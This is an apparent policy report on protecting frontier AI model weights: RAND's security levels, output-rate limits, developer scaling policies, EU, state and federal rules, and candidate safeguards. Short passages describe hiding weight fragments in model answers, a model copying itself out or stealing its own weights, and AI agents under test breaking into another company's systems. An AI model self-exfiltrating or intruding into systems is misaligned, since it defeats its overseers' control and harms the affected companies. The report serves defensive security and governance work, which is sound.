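An SL4 developer has to assume that attackers know of flaws in common software that its makers haven't found, so the most important safeguards are in hardware. The weights sit on physically separate machines whose connections limit how fast data can leave. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this and thought it feasible in the near term, though it was not ready for routine use in mid-2024. RAND doubted that standard cloud services could provide the required isolation, and it expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience far more than SL3.

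At SL5, training and any research that needs direct access to the weights take place on a network with no outside connection. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody may work on the system alone. To serve customers, the developer would run the model on sealed devices that can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible", that some of the work could take years, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

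Some of the requirements are numerical or refer to existing standards:

| Requirement | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people | At least as for SL4 |
| Example limit on data leaving | 1% of the weights' size a year, for researchers running their own code | 5% a year across all network connections | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by any route |
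| Existing standard to match | NIST SP 800-171, later CMMC Level 3 | FedRAMP High | Protection for top-secret compartmented information |

### How long a slow leak would take

The limits on outgoing data rely on weights being very large files. If a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, a thief held to the SL4 limit of 5% a year could take 50 gigabytes a year and would need 20 years to copy everything.

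But the thief may not need all the data. RAND points out that a model can still work well with each weight stored in only 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits, the compressed copy is 250 gigabytes, which would take five years to steal. Some models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of such a model might be dangerous on its own. A quarter of the compressed copy is 62.5 gigabytes, which would take 15 months to steal.

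RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. Applying this assumption to the SL4 limit cuts the allowance to 5 gigabytes a year and raises the time needed to steal the weights from 15 months to 12.5 years. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that compression designed for theft can shorten this time considerably, so a limit that is safe today may become too loose.

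Thieves can also hide pieces of the weights in seemingly ordinary answers to users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would really have given those answers. This is meant to slow a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, as a step from SL3 towards SL4. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits in general. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive.

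### An outcome and a checklist

Each level combines an outcome standard with a prescriptive list. For SL3, the outcome is stopping OC3 attackers, and the list is the SL3 benchmark. A law could require developers to be able to keep out OC3 attackers and leave the means open, or it could require them to implement the SL3 benchmark and have inspectors check each item.

The outcome is hard to enforce as worded. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. Neither a single theft nor years without one would prove whether a developer had complied with such a rule. A regulator would need to replace this wording with a test that a developer can pass or fail.

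The checklist is easier to inspect, but RAND says it is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and some items would cause trouble if a legislature copied them into law. The SL2 benchmark suggests making staff change their passwords every few months, a practice that OMB told federal agencies in 2022 to drop. One option for SL5 requires an enclosure that meets level 6 of a federal standard for cryptographic equipment, but that standard has only four levels.

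The link between each level's list of measures and its intended outcome also rests on expert judgement. Expert opinions on the SL4 and SL5 lists ranged from the view that the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker to the view that nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer could therefore complete the SL4 list without achieving the SL4 outcome, or achieve it with a different list. The evidence is better for SL1 and SL2, where the experts largely agreed, but those levels aren't meant to stop the attackers that governments worry about most.

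### Work towards SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, has made the most detailed attempt to turn a security level into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, sets out requirements that developers would have to plan for years ahead, such as special buildings and hardware. The Task Force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though according to the acknowledgements this doesn't imply endorsement.

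The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, so it lists only what a developer must add to or change in that catalogue. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also recommends starting from NIST's controls, because current data-centre standards don't fully cover AI equipment.

Under the draft, a developer works on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where software can access the weights. Each enclave occupies a single building, runs only approved and signed code, and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted disks. This could rule out training one model across several distant data centres, which now exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues ask for ideas on how to avoid that.

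The draft also lists other unsolved problems. Private companies may not be able to vet staff well enough without government help. Nobody can reliably detect training data that an attacker has doctored. Current AI chips lack some of the protection the draft requires, and new hardware features take years to develop.

The draft also makes a company's own chief security officer or site manager responsible for accrediting its buildings. That is practical for a voluntary standard, but a regulator would presumably want an outsider to do it, because defence contractors' self-assessments proved unreliable.

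RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, and says that companies could build SL5 data centres today with proven technology. This conflicts with RAND's earlier view less than it seems to, because the proposed centres would run only finished models, with fixed software, few outside connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response. They would not protect a model during training, and RAND is still asking others to start on detailed designs and prototypes.

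Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have extended the scale to research secrets, defining five matching levels and listing 44 ways to steal such secrets. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5. Without a special effort, developers seem unlikely to reach it for some time. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the current path, AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

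### What developers have promised

A company can change its own voluntary standard, as Anthropic has done. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to set "AI Safety Levels", and the third, ASL-3, included a security standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the range of threats that standard covered. According to Anthropic (2026), the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days after it took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

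RAND's SL3 covers insiders, including senior researchers. A developer could therefore meet the revised ASL-3 standard and still fall short of SL3, even though both are numbered 3. Anthropic published the change and called it minor. An outside regulator would at least have made the company justify the change before the standard took effect.

Anthropic made a larger change to its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, the company had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better, and to fund ambitious research on stopping the best-resourced attackers. It recommends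 security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons. But it doesn't promise to reach SL4 if its competitors don't, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

Common legal requirements are meant to solve this competition problem. As a partial exception, Anthropic says that when it has a clear lead, it would delay its own work until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained.

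The other four developers' frameworks, as published in 2025, were generally less specific about attackers:

- *Google DeepMind* tied its recommendations directly to RAND's scale, from SL2 for some dangerous capabilities to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Like Anthropic, it said that the benefit depends on other developers doing the same.
- *OpenAI* listed kinds of safeguards for models it rates "High", such as access management and independent audits, but named no RAND level. It said it would halt development of a "Critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards.
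- *xAI* said its security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor", which is close to the outside attackers in OC3.
- *Meta* promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which leaves it a lot of room.

These documents change often. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a regulator relying on such promises would have to keep checking which version was in force.

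### Levels reached and weights lost

There is little public evidence about developers' actual security. Faisal, citing the Financial Times, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, but there seem to be no comparable published ratings of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that security varies across the industry and may not be enough against sophisticated attackers.

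It also says that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. The known losses are leaks by people who already had copies. In early 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024, a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Stronger logins at either company would not have prevented these leaks, so a rule on weights also has to cover the copies a developer gives to others.

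Thefts of other secrets show how long an insider can go unnoticed. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres in May 2022, and Google did not find out until late 2023. State hackers may be even harder to catch. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Fifteen years without a known theft

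Suppose five developers go three years without a known theft. If each developer has the same chance *p* of losing its weights in any year, independently of the others, the chance of no thefts in those 15 developer-years is (1 − *p*)^15, which is about 5% when *p* is 18%. The record therefore gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 18% on each developer's yearly chance of theft.

An upper bound of 18% is a weak guarantee, because at that rate the chance that at least one of the five developers loses its weights in a given year is 1 − 0.82^5, or about 63%. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, the five would need about 298 developer-years without a loss, or about 60 years each.

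The calculation also assumes that someone notices every theft. If developers notice only some of them, the bound rises:

| Share of thefts noticed | Upper bound on the yearly theft rate |
|---|---|
| All | 18% |
| Half | 36% |
| A quarter | 72% |
| Less than 18% | None |

In the last case, every developer could be losing its weights every year and the record might still show no thefts. The record also doesn't show who tried to steal weights. If no intelligence agency made a serious attempt in those three years, the absence of theft is no evidence of whether developers' security met SL4. Past years may also be a poor guide to later ones, since attackers have more reason to steal more capable models.

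### What tests and plan reviews add

With a staged attack, the regulator at least knows that someone tried and roughly how capable they were. The definition of OC3 could almost serve as a test plan, in which ten experienced professionals have several months and up to $1 million to try to reach the weights. Testing five developers once a year at this level would cost about $5 million. Testing all five at OC4 would cost about $50 million, which a government could afford, but at OC5 it would cost $5 billion, which nobody is likely to pay.

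Suppose testers attack each of the five developers twice a year for three years and fail all 30 times. By the same method as before, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such an attack succeeds is about 10%. This is more useful than the 18% from the clean record because it concerns a known kind of attack. But the calculation treats the developers as equally secure, and it applies only to attacks that the testers are able and allowed to carry out. They can't bribe or threaten staff, for example, and few will know as many secret software flaws as an intelligence agency does.

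Testers can make up for some of this by starting with an employee's password, or from a machine inside the network, as though they had already used a secret flaw to get there. RAND also recommends testing each layer of defence separately and treating the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. At SL4, the developer keeps a program beside the weights that constantly tries to copy itself out to the internet, so a new gap would be discovered soon after it opened.

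A review of a developer's security plan can cover threats that a test has to leave out. A reviewer can ask how the company would notice a bribed engineer, who supplies its chips, and whether an old copy of the weights remains on a less secure server, since one forgotten copy can defeat an otherwise excellent system. For SL5, where a realistic test is out of reach, plan review and tests of individual parts would have to provide most of the evidence. Nuclear regulators also approve plans against a defined attacker, but they then stage a full mock attack.

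But a plan review is limited by what the reviewers know about how states attack. RAND's experts disagreed so much about SL4 and SL5 that two qualified reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same plan. A regulator could reduce these problems by using several reviewers, giving them access to classified intelligence, and requiring them to record where they disagree.

### Objections to the levels

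Higher security levels are expensive. If each member of SL4's 100-person security team costs $400,000 a year, the team costs $40 million before the developer pays for guards, buildings or special hardware. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model can afford this, but a small competitor may not be able to. Regulators can limit the cost by applying the higher levels only to models whose theft would be dangerous, as RAND and the SL5 Task Force both intend, but they would need a reliable way to identify those models.

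The higher security levels slow research because they restrict how freely researchers can examine weights and how quickly they can try new code. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could never be secure unless developers cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better software would help by giving most researchers what they need, which is a model's answers or some internal measurements, without access to the weight files. The SL5 Task Force also proposes preparing early and imposing the full restrictions only when a model needs them. This saves years of inconvenience, but the switch takes six months, and a state that sees it coming has a reason to steal the weights before it is complete.

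*AI-assisted attackers.* The attacker classes rest on an assumption about how much work each person can do, and AI is changing that. If AI agents let two people do the work of ten, a group with a small budget could mount an OC3 attack. Nevo also expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. The classes can remain useful if regulators keep updating what attackers in each one can do, for instance by giving test teams the best AI models available. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. It is harder to say what to do if the developer's own model tries to steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues count this as an insider threat and say that many of the defences against states would help, but they leave specific measures to a later draft.

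*Copying through outputs.* Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, needs no access to the weights. RAND includes it among its 38 attack methods. Its SL3 benchmark calls for limits on how fast each account can query the model and monitoring for suspicious patterns across many accounts, but RAND considers such defences less reliable than most of the others. The copier does have to collect the answers and pay for training, and usually ends up with an imperfect imitation. Someone who steals the weights gets the original and can also remove its safeguards, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. Protecting the weights is therefore worthwhile, but if a developer protects nothing else, its model can still be imitated more cheaply through its outputs.

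Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is nothing left to steal. If anyone can download an equally capable model, guarding a closed one protects its owner's business but does little for public safety. So strong security mostly gains time until someone releases an equal model. That time may be valuable, since closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and governments can use it to prepare for what the next open model will be able to do. A company that plans to release its weights also has a reason to guard them until it has finished testing, because it can't take them back if the tests reveal a danger.

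## What laws, bills and agreements require of AI developers

No law in force appears to require a developer to reach any of RAND's security levels. Under an EU code of practice, developers decide which attackers to defend against and then follow a list of safeguards. Three American states have passed laws requiring large developers to publish and follow a security plan. The US government has relied mostly on export controls, purchasing rules and voluntary agreements, and several bills that could go further are before Congress.

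### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the models and the sites that hold them. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives companies a way to meet the requirement. The code is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can also demonstrate compliance by other means.

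A company that signs the code first sets a "Security Goal", which specifies the kinds of attacker its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. The code doesn't mention foreign intelligence services, but a company with a leading model would struggle to argue that none of them is interested in it.

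The company then puts in place the safeguards in an appendix, which pairs each one with an objective. These are some of the pairs that concern model weights:

| Objective | Listed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy | A secure register of all devices and locations that hold weights |
| Stop copying to unmanaged devices | Access controls, with an alert if someone tries |
| Protect weights in storage and transit | Strong encryption, with the keys in a tamper-resistant chip |
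| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing, "as appropriate" |
| Prevent unnecessary access | Approval of each person and program, with a review at least every six months |
| Make theft through software harder | Measures such as limits on how fast data can leave |
| Keep out malicious insiders | Background checks on people who could read or change the weights |
| Stop a model from copying itself out | Isolated environments for running it |

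The code lets a company replace a listed safeguard with a compensating control, meaning another safeguard that achieves the same objective. For example, the company might keep its encryption keys in a separate security device instead of a chip in each server. The code therefore combines an outcome standard with a prescriptive list.

Some of the requirements are weak. The list includes multi-factor authentication but doesn't specify that it must resist phishing, so codes sent by text message would count. A company whose security goal covers skilled attackers would presumably need security keys anyway. The code calls for frequent staged attacks, but only "as appropriate". It calls for outside security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company is the first to judge whether it is.

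The company must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company describes the goal and the safeguards, justifies any substitutions, and explains how far the safeguards match outside guidance. The code gives RAND's 2024 report as an example of such guidance. The AI Office can object, but the company doesn't need its approval before releasing the model. For nuclear plants, by contrast, the NRC specifies the attacker a plant must be able to defend against and approves the security plan in advance.

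The code sensibly exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion. A company that follows the code could still be fined, because following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Most leading American developers signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter that contains the security rules, and Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

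### Three states that require a plan

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies in full to "large frontier developers", meaning companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The company may black out details that would help an attacker. It is legally bound to follow the framework it publishes.

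The law sets no minimum level of security. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that everyone with access to its weights will use a security key, but leaves ten accounts on passwords. A second promises "reasonable access controls" and uses passwords throughout. The first has broken the law by breaking its promise, while the second may not have, even though the second's weights are easier to steal. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to keep its framework vague.

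Under SB 53, a company can also weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. When Anthropic narrowed the threats its ASL-3 standard covered in 2025, it called the change minor. A company doing the same under SB 53 might argue that the change was not material and that it didn't have to explain it.

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote it to cover the same companies and ten topics, but the developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. "Reasonable access controls" would probably not be detailed enough. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the programme, and developers will pay for it. The programme should therefore be less exposed to the budget shortages that stopped federal health-privacy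 audits. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signing, the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in January 2028.

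| Instrument | Kind of rule | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Deadline for reporting stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Outcome chosen by the developer, plus listed safeguards or equivalents | AI Office, using the developer's reports | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | 5 days |
| California | Published plan that binds its author | Attorney General, with no routine inspections | $1 million per violation | 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury |
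| New York | The same, "in detail" | State office; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Illinois | Published plan that binds its author | Yearly private audit; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 72 hours, on the same condition |

Under the condition in the last column, a developer would probably not have to tell any of the three states if a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and used them quietly, because nobody would be injured at first. The EU code requires developers to report a serious breach, including theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some of SB 53's incident categories to incidents that result in harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million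 to $1 million.

### Enforcing a company's own promises

In Illinois, the auditor will see the developer's unredacted framework and report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other.

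These protections are useful, but the developer still picks and pays the auditor, the arrangement that led to false reports in Gujarat. The Illinois auditor also checks whether the developer kept its promises, not whether keeping them would stop a thief, so a developer with a weak plan could receive a perfect report.

California's SB 53 doesn't provide for an auditor, so the Attorney General may hear of a broken promise only if an employee reports it. The law forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report violations, if those staff are responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. Unlike the False Claims Act, it doesn't offer them a share of the penalty. Legislators also removed the protection for contractors, even though an outside consultant found the true security score at MORSE Corp.

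The penalties are small for companies of this size, so the fine alone gives them little reason to keep an expensive promise. A developer that promised in its framework to use the $20 million-a-year safeguard from the earlier example, and then skipped it, would save a net $19 million in the first year, even if California was certain to find out and impose the full $1 million for one violation. However, a court might count several violations, and the bad publicity could cost far more than the fine.

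### Export controls on model weights

The Commerce Department has tried to use export law to control the movement of weights. In January 2025, under President Biden, it issued the AI diffusion rule, which mainly limited exports of advanced chips. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies could keep such weights in approved foreign data centres that met security conditions based partly on FedRAMP's High baseline. RAND treats that baseline as a match for SL4.

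The conditions could have become the first federal minimum for protecting weights, though they would have applied only to weights stored outside the United States. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

A year later it used the same powers against a single company. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, gives the sequence:

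- On 12 June 2026 the department wrote to Anthropic, requiring a licence before the company exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models. This applied even to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff in the United States.
- Anthropic couldn't cut off only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.
- On 26 June the department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again.
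- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The department acted after learning of a way to bypass the models' guardrails that could have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The reported problem was what users could make the models do rather than how well Anthropic protected the weights. The order limited who could have the models but didn't specify any safeguards for the weights.

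Its effect was still much greater than that of a $1 million fine, because customers lost a leading model for almost three weeks. The department needed only a letter, while a state attorney general has to win a case in court. But export law is poorly suited to protecting model weights inside a company, because it sorts people by nationality. It can shut out a trusted foreign engineer while leaving a careless American with full access.

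### Purchasing rules and voluntary standards

The government can also set security conditions for the AI it buys. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI systems it acquires, including their weights. The framework must address theft, tampering and insider threats, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems. The department must write the framework into contracts.

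The act suggests building on existing programmes such as CMMC, but the department has suspended CMMC's outside assessments. A framework that relied on contractors' own statements would have the weakness that CMMC was created to fix. The act's framework would also bind only companies that want defence contracts.

NIST has been working on standards that such contracts could use. In August 2025 it proposed a series of overlays that adapt its main catalogue of controls to AI, including one for developers. The overlays are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

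President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, is voluntary for developers too. According to Mills, it told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified way of measuring how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. It also ordered a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The measurements could help a future regulator decide which models need the strongest protection, since a model that is better at hacking is worth more to a thief.

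### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. It should also make sure that they don't hack into other systems.
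2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. But the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

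Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the White House announced deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the internal controls, which the auditors will measure against, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

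As Mascellino describes them, the four layers address dangerous or disobedient models, not model theft, so a company could satisfy all four and leave its weights on a badly protected server. The structure could still help protect weights if the standards due in January cover weight security, because managers have a harder time misleading a board committee that hears directly from an outside auditor.

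### Bills before Congress

Congress has several proposals to choose from, and their drafters have concentrated mostly on what a model might do after its release:

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who would check | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published framework that covers weight security | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and sent to two House committees |
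| Great American AI Act | National framework for AI, from which the FRONTIER Act developed | Not settled | Discussion draft |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes | Under negotiation | No published text by 14 September 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | Review of dangerous abilities before release | NSA | Introduced on 18 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluation by outsiders | Evaluators who need no licence | Leaked on 16 October 2026; Anthropic promised to revise it |

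None of these had become law by 5 December 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need reintroducing.

The FRONTIER Act would change the duty to protect weights the most. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a framework, as in California, and the framework would have to cover the cybersecurity of model weights. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would write rules setting a framework's minimum contents. That official could end the advantage of vague promises by requiring, for example, that every framework specify an attacker and the results of a staged attack. The official could also set a very low minimum, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on who held the job.

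*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge that decision in federal court. A duty to design products "with the goal" of preventing catastrophes is looser than an outcome standard, because a company can sincerely pursue that goal and still fail. Blocking a release also doesn't protect the model's weights from theft. A thief may prefer an unreleased model, and can steal it as easily as a released one because the weights exist once training ends.

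Under the American AI Security Act, developers would have to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, so that the agency could test their usefulness for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA could take its own copy of the weights, which would create another copy to guard, or work on the developer's machines, which would require the developer to open a new route into its most sensitive systems. Either arrangement could be safe, but the law would need to specify one.

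Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. OpenAI has also asked for binding rules, including stronger cybersecurity requirements for itself and its competitors (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). Such rules favour large developers, which may be part of their appeal.

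A federal law could also leave model weights with less legal protection than they have now. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and Anthropic's draft would override some. If Congress replaced the three state laws with a duty of care that didn't mention weights, U.S. law might no longer require developers to publish how they protect their weights.

### A lawsuit after the harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case is less than three weeks old and concerns harm by a company's models rather than theft of their weights, but it is a good example of how a court applies an outcome standard after something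 has gone wrong.

The court must decide what a careful developer would have foreseen and done. It can examine the safeguards OpenAI had and how they failed, which is better evidence than an inspector usually has before a failure. Other developers could also learn from its decision what the law requires of them. But the court will judge with hindsight, and its verdict will come too late for a company that wants to know today whether its safeguards are adequate.

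Lawsuits would work less well for stolen weights, so they can add to a security rule for weights but are a poor substitute for one. The break-in had an identifiable victim, whereas a developer may never notice that someone has copied its weights. Even if it did, the thief might use the model in secret years later, and a court would struggle to trace the damage to one weak password at the developer.

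### RAND's proposed regimes

Mitch and colleagues designed three possible compliance regimes for AI developers, and compared them with self-regulation supported by government advice and intelligence:

| Regime | Who runs it | Requirements | Strongest sanction | Security | Likely compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | New institute in the Commerce Department | Mix of prescriptive, outcome and risk-based rules | Suspension of operations | High | High |
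| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Prescriptive and risk-based, in three tiers | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium that includes developers | Probably prescriptive, with some flexibility | Loss of certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation | Each developer | Whatever the developer chooses | None | Low | Low |

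The last two columns are the researchers' judgements. They expected the mandatory regime to burden industry most, and industry certification and self-regulation to burden it least.

Under the mandatory regime, a developer would register its model and assess itself, and the institute would assign the model to a risk tier. The developer would then submit a security plan for approval, and later face inspections, quarterly risk reports and attacks by government testers. The goals would include protection against foreign states. This is the only one of the four options in which a government body would set the goal, approve the plan and test the result.

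The "high" compliance rating seems optimistic. It rests on the regime's legal authority and wide coverage, but OMB's logging memo had both, and most agencies still missed its deadlines. The power to suspend a company's operations would help if the institute were willing to use it.

The existing laws and agreements fall between these designs. California, New York and Illinois make participation mandatory, as in the first regime, but let each developer set its own requirements, as in self-regulation. Section 1513 resembles the second regime. The White House accord is closest to industry certification, since the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and will have outside auditors. However, it has no certificate that a company could lose.

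Congress could build the mandatory regime in stages, since the FRONTIER Act already provides for a Commerce Department official, published frameworks and outside verifiers. Congress would have to add tests by the government's own hackers and approval of security plans. These are the most expensive parts, and the department's current AI centre is small.

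## Which specific safeguards could be required of AI developers

A regulator would have to decide what to require before government testers could judge a developer's security. Most of the evidence on how organisations respond to security rules comes from federal agencies, which differ from AI developers in several ways.

### How far the federal record transfers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten, whereas the 23 large civilian agencies ran 6,218 computer systems in fiscal 2022. A regulator could read every developer's security plan and stage a test attack on each one every year, which makes an outcome standard more practical. But with so few companies, it couldn't compare a large group under a rule with a similar group outside it, as CISA did for patching, so it would learn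 slowly which rules work. It would also deal with the same companies all the time and might come to share their views.

Tight budgets and old systems held back many agencies. Frontier developers have far more money, and much of their equipment is new, so a regulator can set shorter deadlines and grant fewer extensions. Money doesn't solve every problem, though. Unprotected exceptions left agencies open to phishing, and when Anthropic described its new security measures in May 2025, the first item on its list of remaining work was reducing exceptions and bypasses to its own controls.

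Because of their technical skill, developers can often find a better safeguard than a regulator would think of, which is a reason to leave them some choice. The same skill can also help them satisfy the wording of a rule with as little effort as possible, and a regulator with fewer experts may not notice.

An agency's valuable data is spread over many systems, while a developer's weights are a few very large files. This favours prescription, because a rule can cover every copy of the weights and every route out. It also makes partial compliance less useful, because a developer that protects 19 of 20 copies can still have the whole model stolen, whereas an agency that protects 95% of its records has protected most of its data.

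Foreign governments attack both federal agencies and AI developers, so the agencies' breaches are a warning for developers. State hackers got in through a contractor's login, a supplier's software update and a stolen signing key. Stronger logins for the agencies' own staff would have stopped at most the first of these.

Unlike agencies, AI developers have competitors, and a developer that loses a month to security work may fall behind. Developers therefore have more reason than agencies to cut corners and to want rules that bind their competitors. Researchers will also look for ways around a safeguard that slows them down every day, which makes it less effective.

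### Seven candidates

Candidate safeguards can be compared by whether there is evidence that they work, whether an outsider can check them, whether the requirement will stay valid as technology changes, and how much they burden researchers. The answers below are judgements, because there are few public tests of these safeguards at AI developers.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Outside check | Stays valid? | Cost to researchers |
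|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant logins | Strong, against phishing | Easy | Yes, if the rule names no product | Seconds per login |
| Inventory of weight copies | Indirect | Fairly easy | Yes | Low once automated |
| Two-person approval for export | Indirect | Easy to test | Yes | Low if exports are rare |
| Limit on outbound data | Sound in principle, little field evidence | Easy | Yes, but any fixed speed will date | Low to high, depending on the site |
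| Confidential computing | Partial, with known gaps | Partly | Changes with each generation of chips | Moderate |
| Staff vetting | Weak | Procedure only | Yes | Moderate, and uneven |
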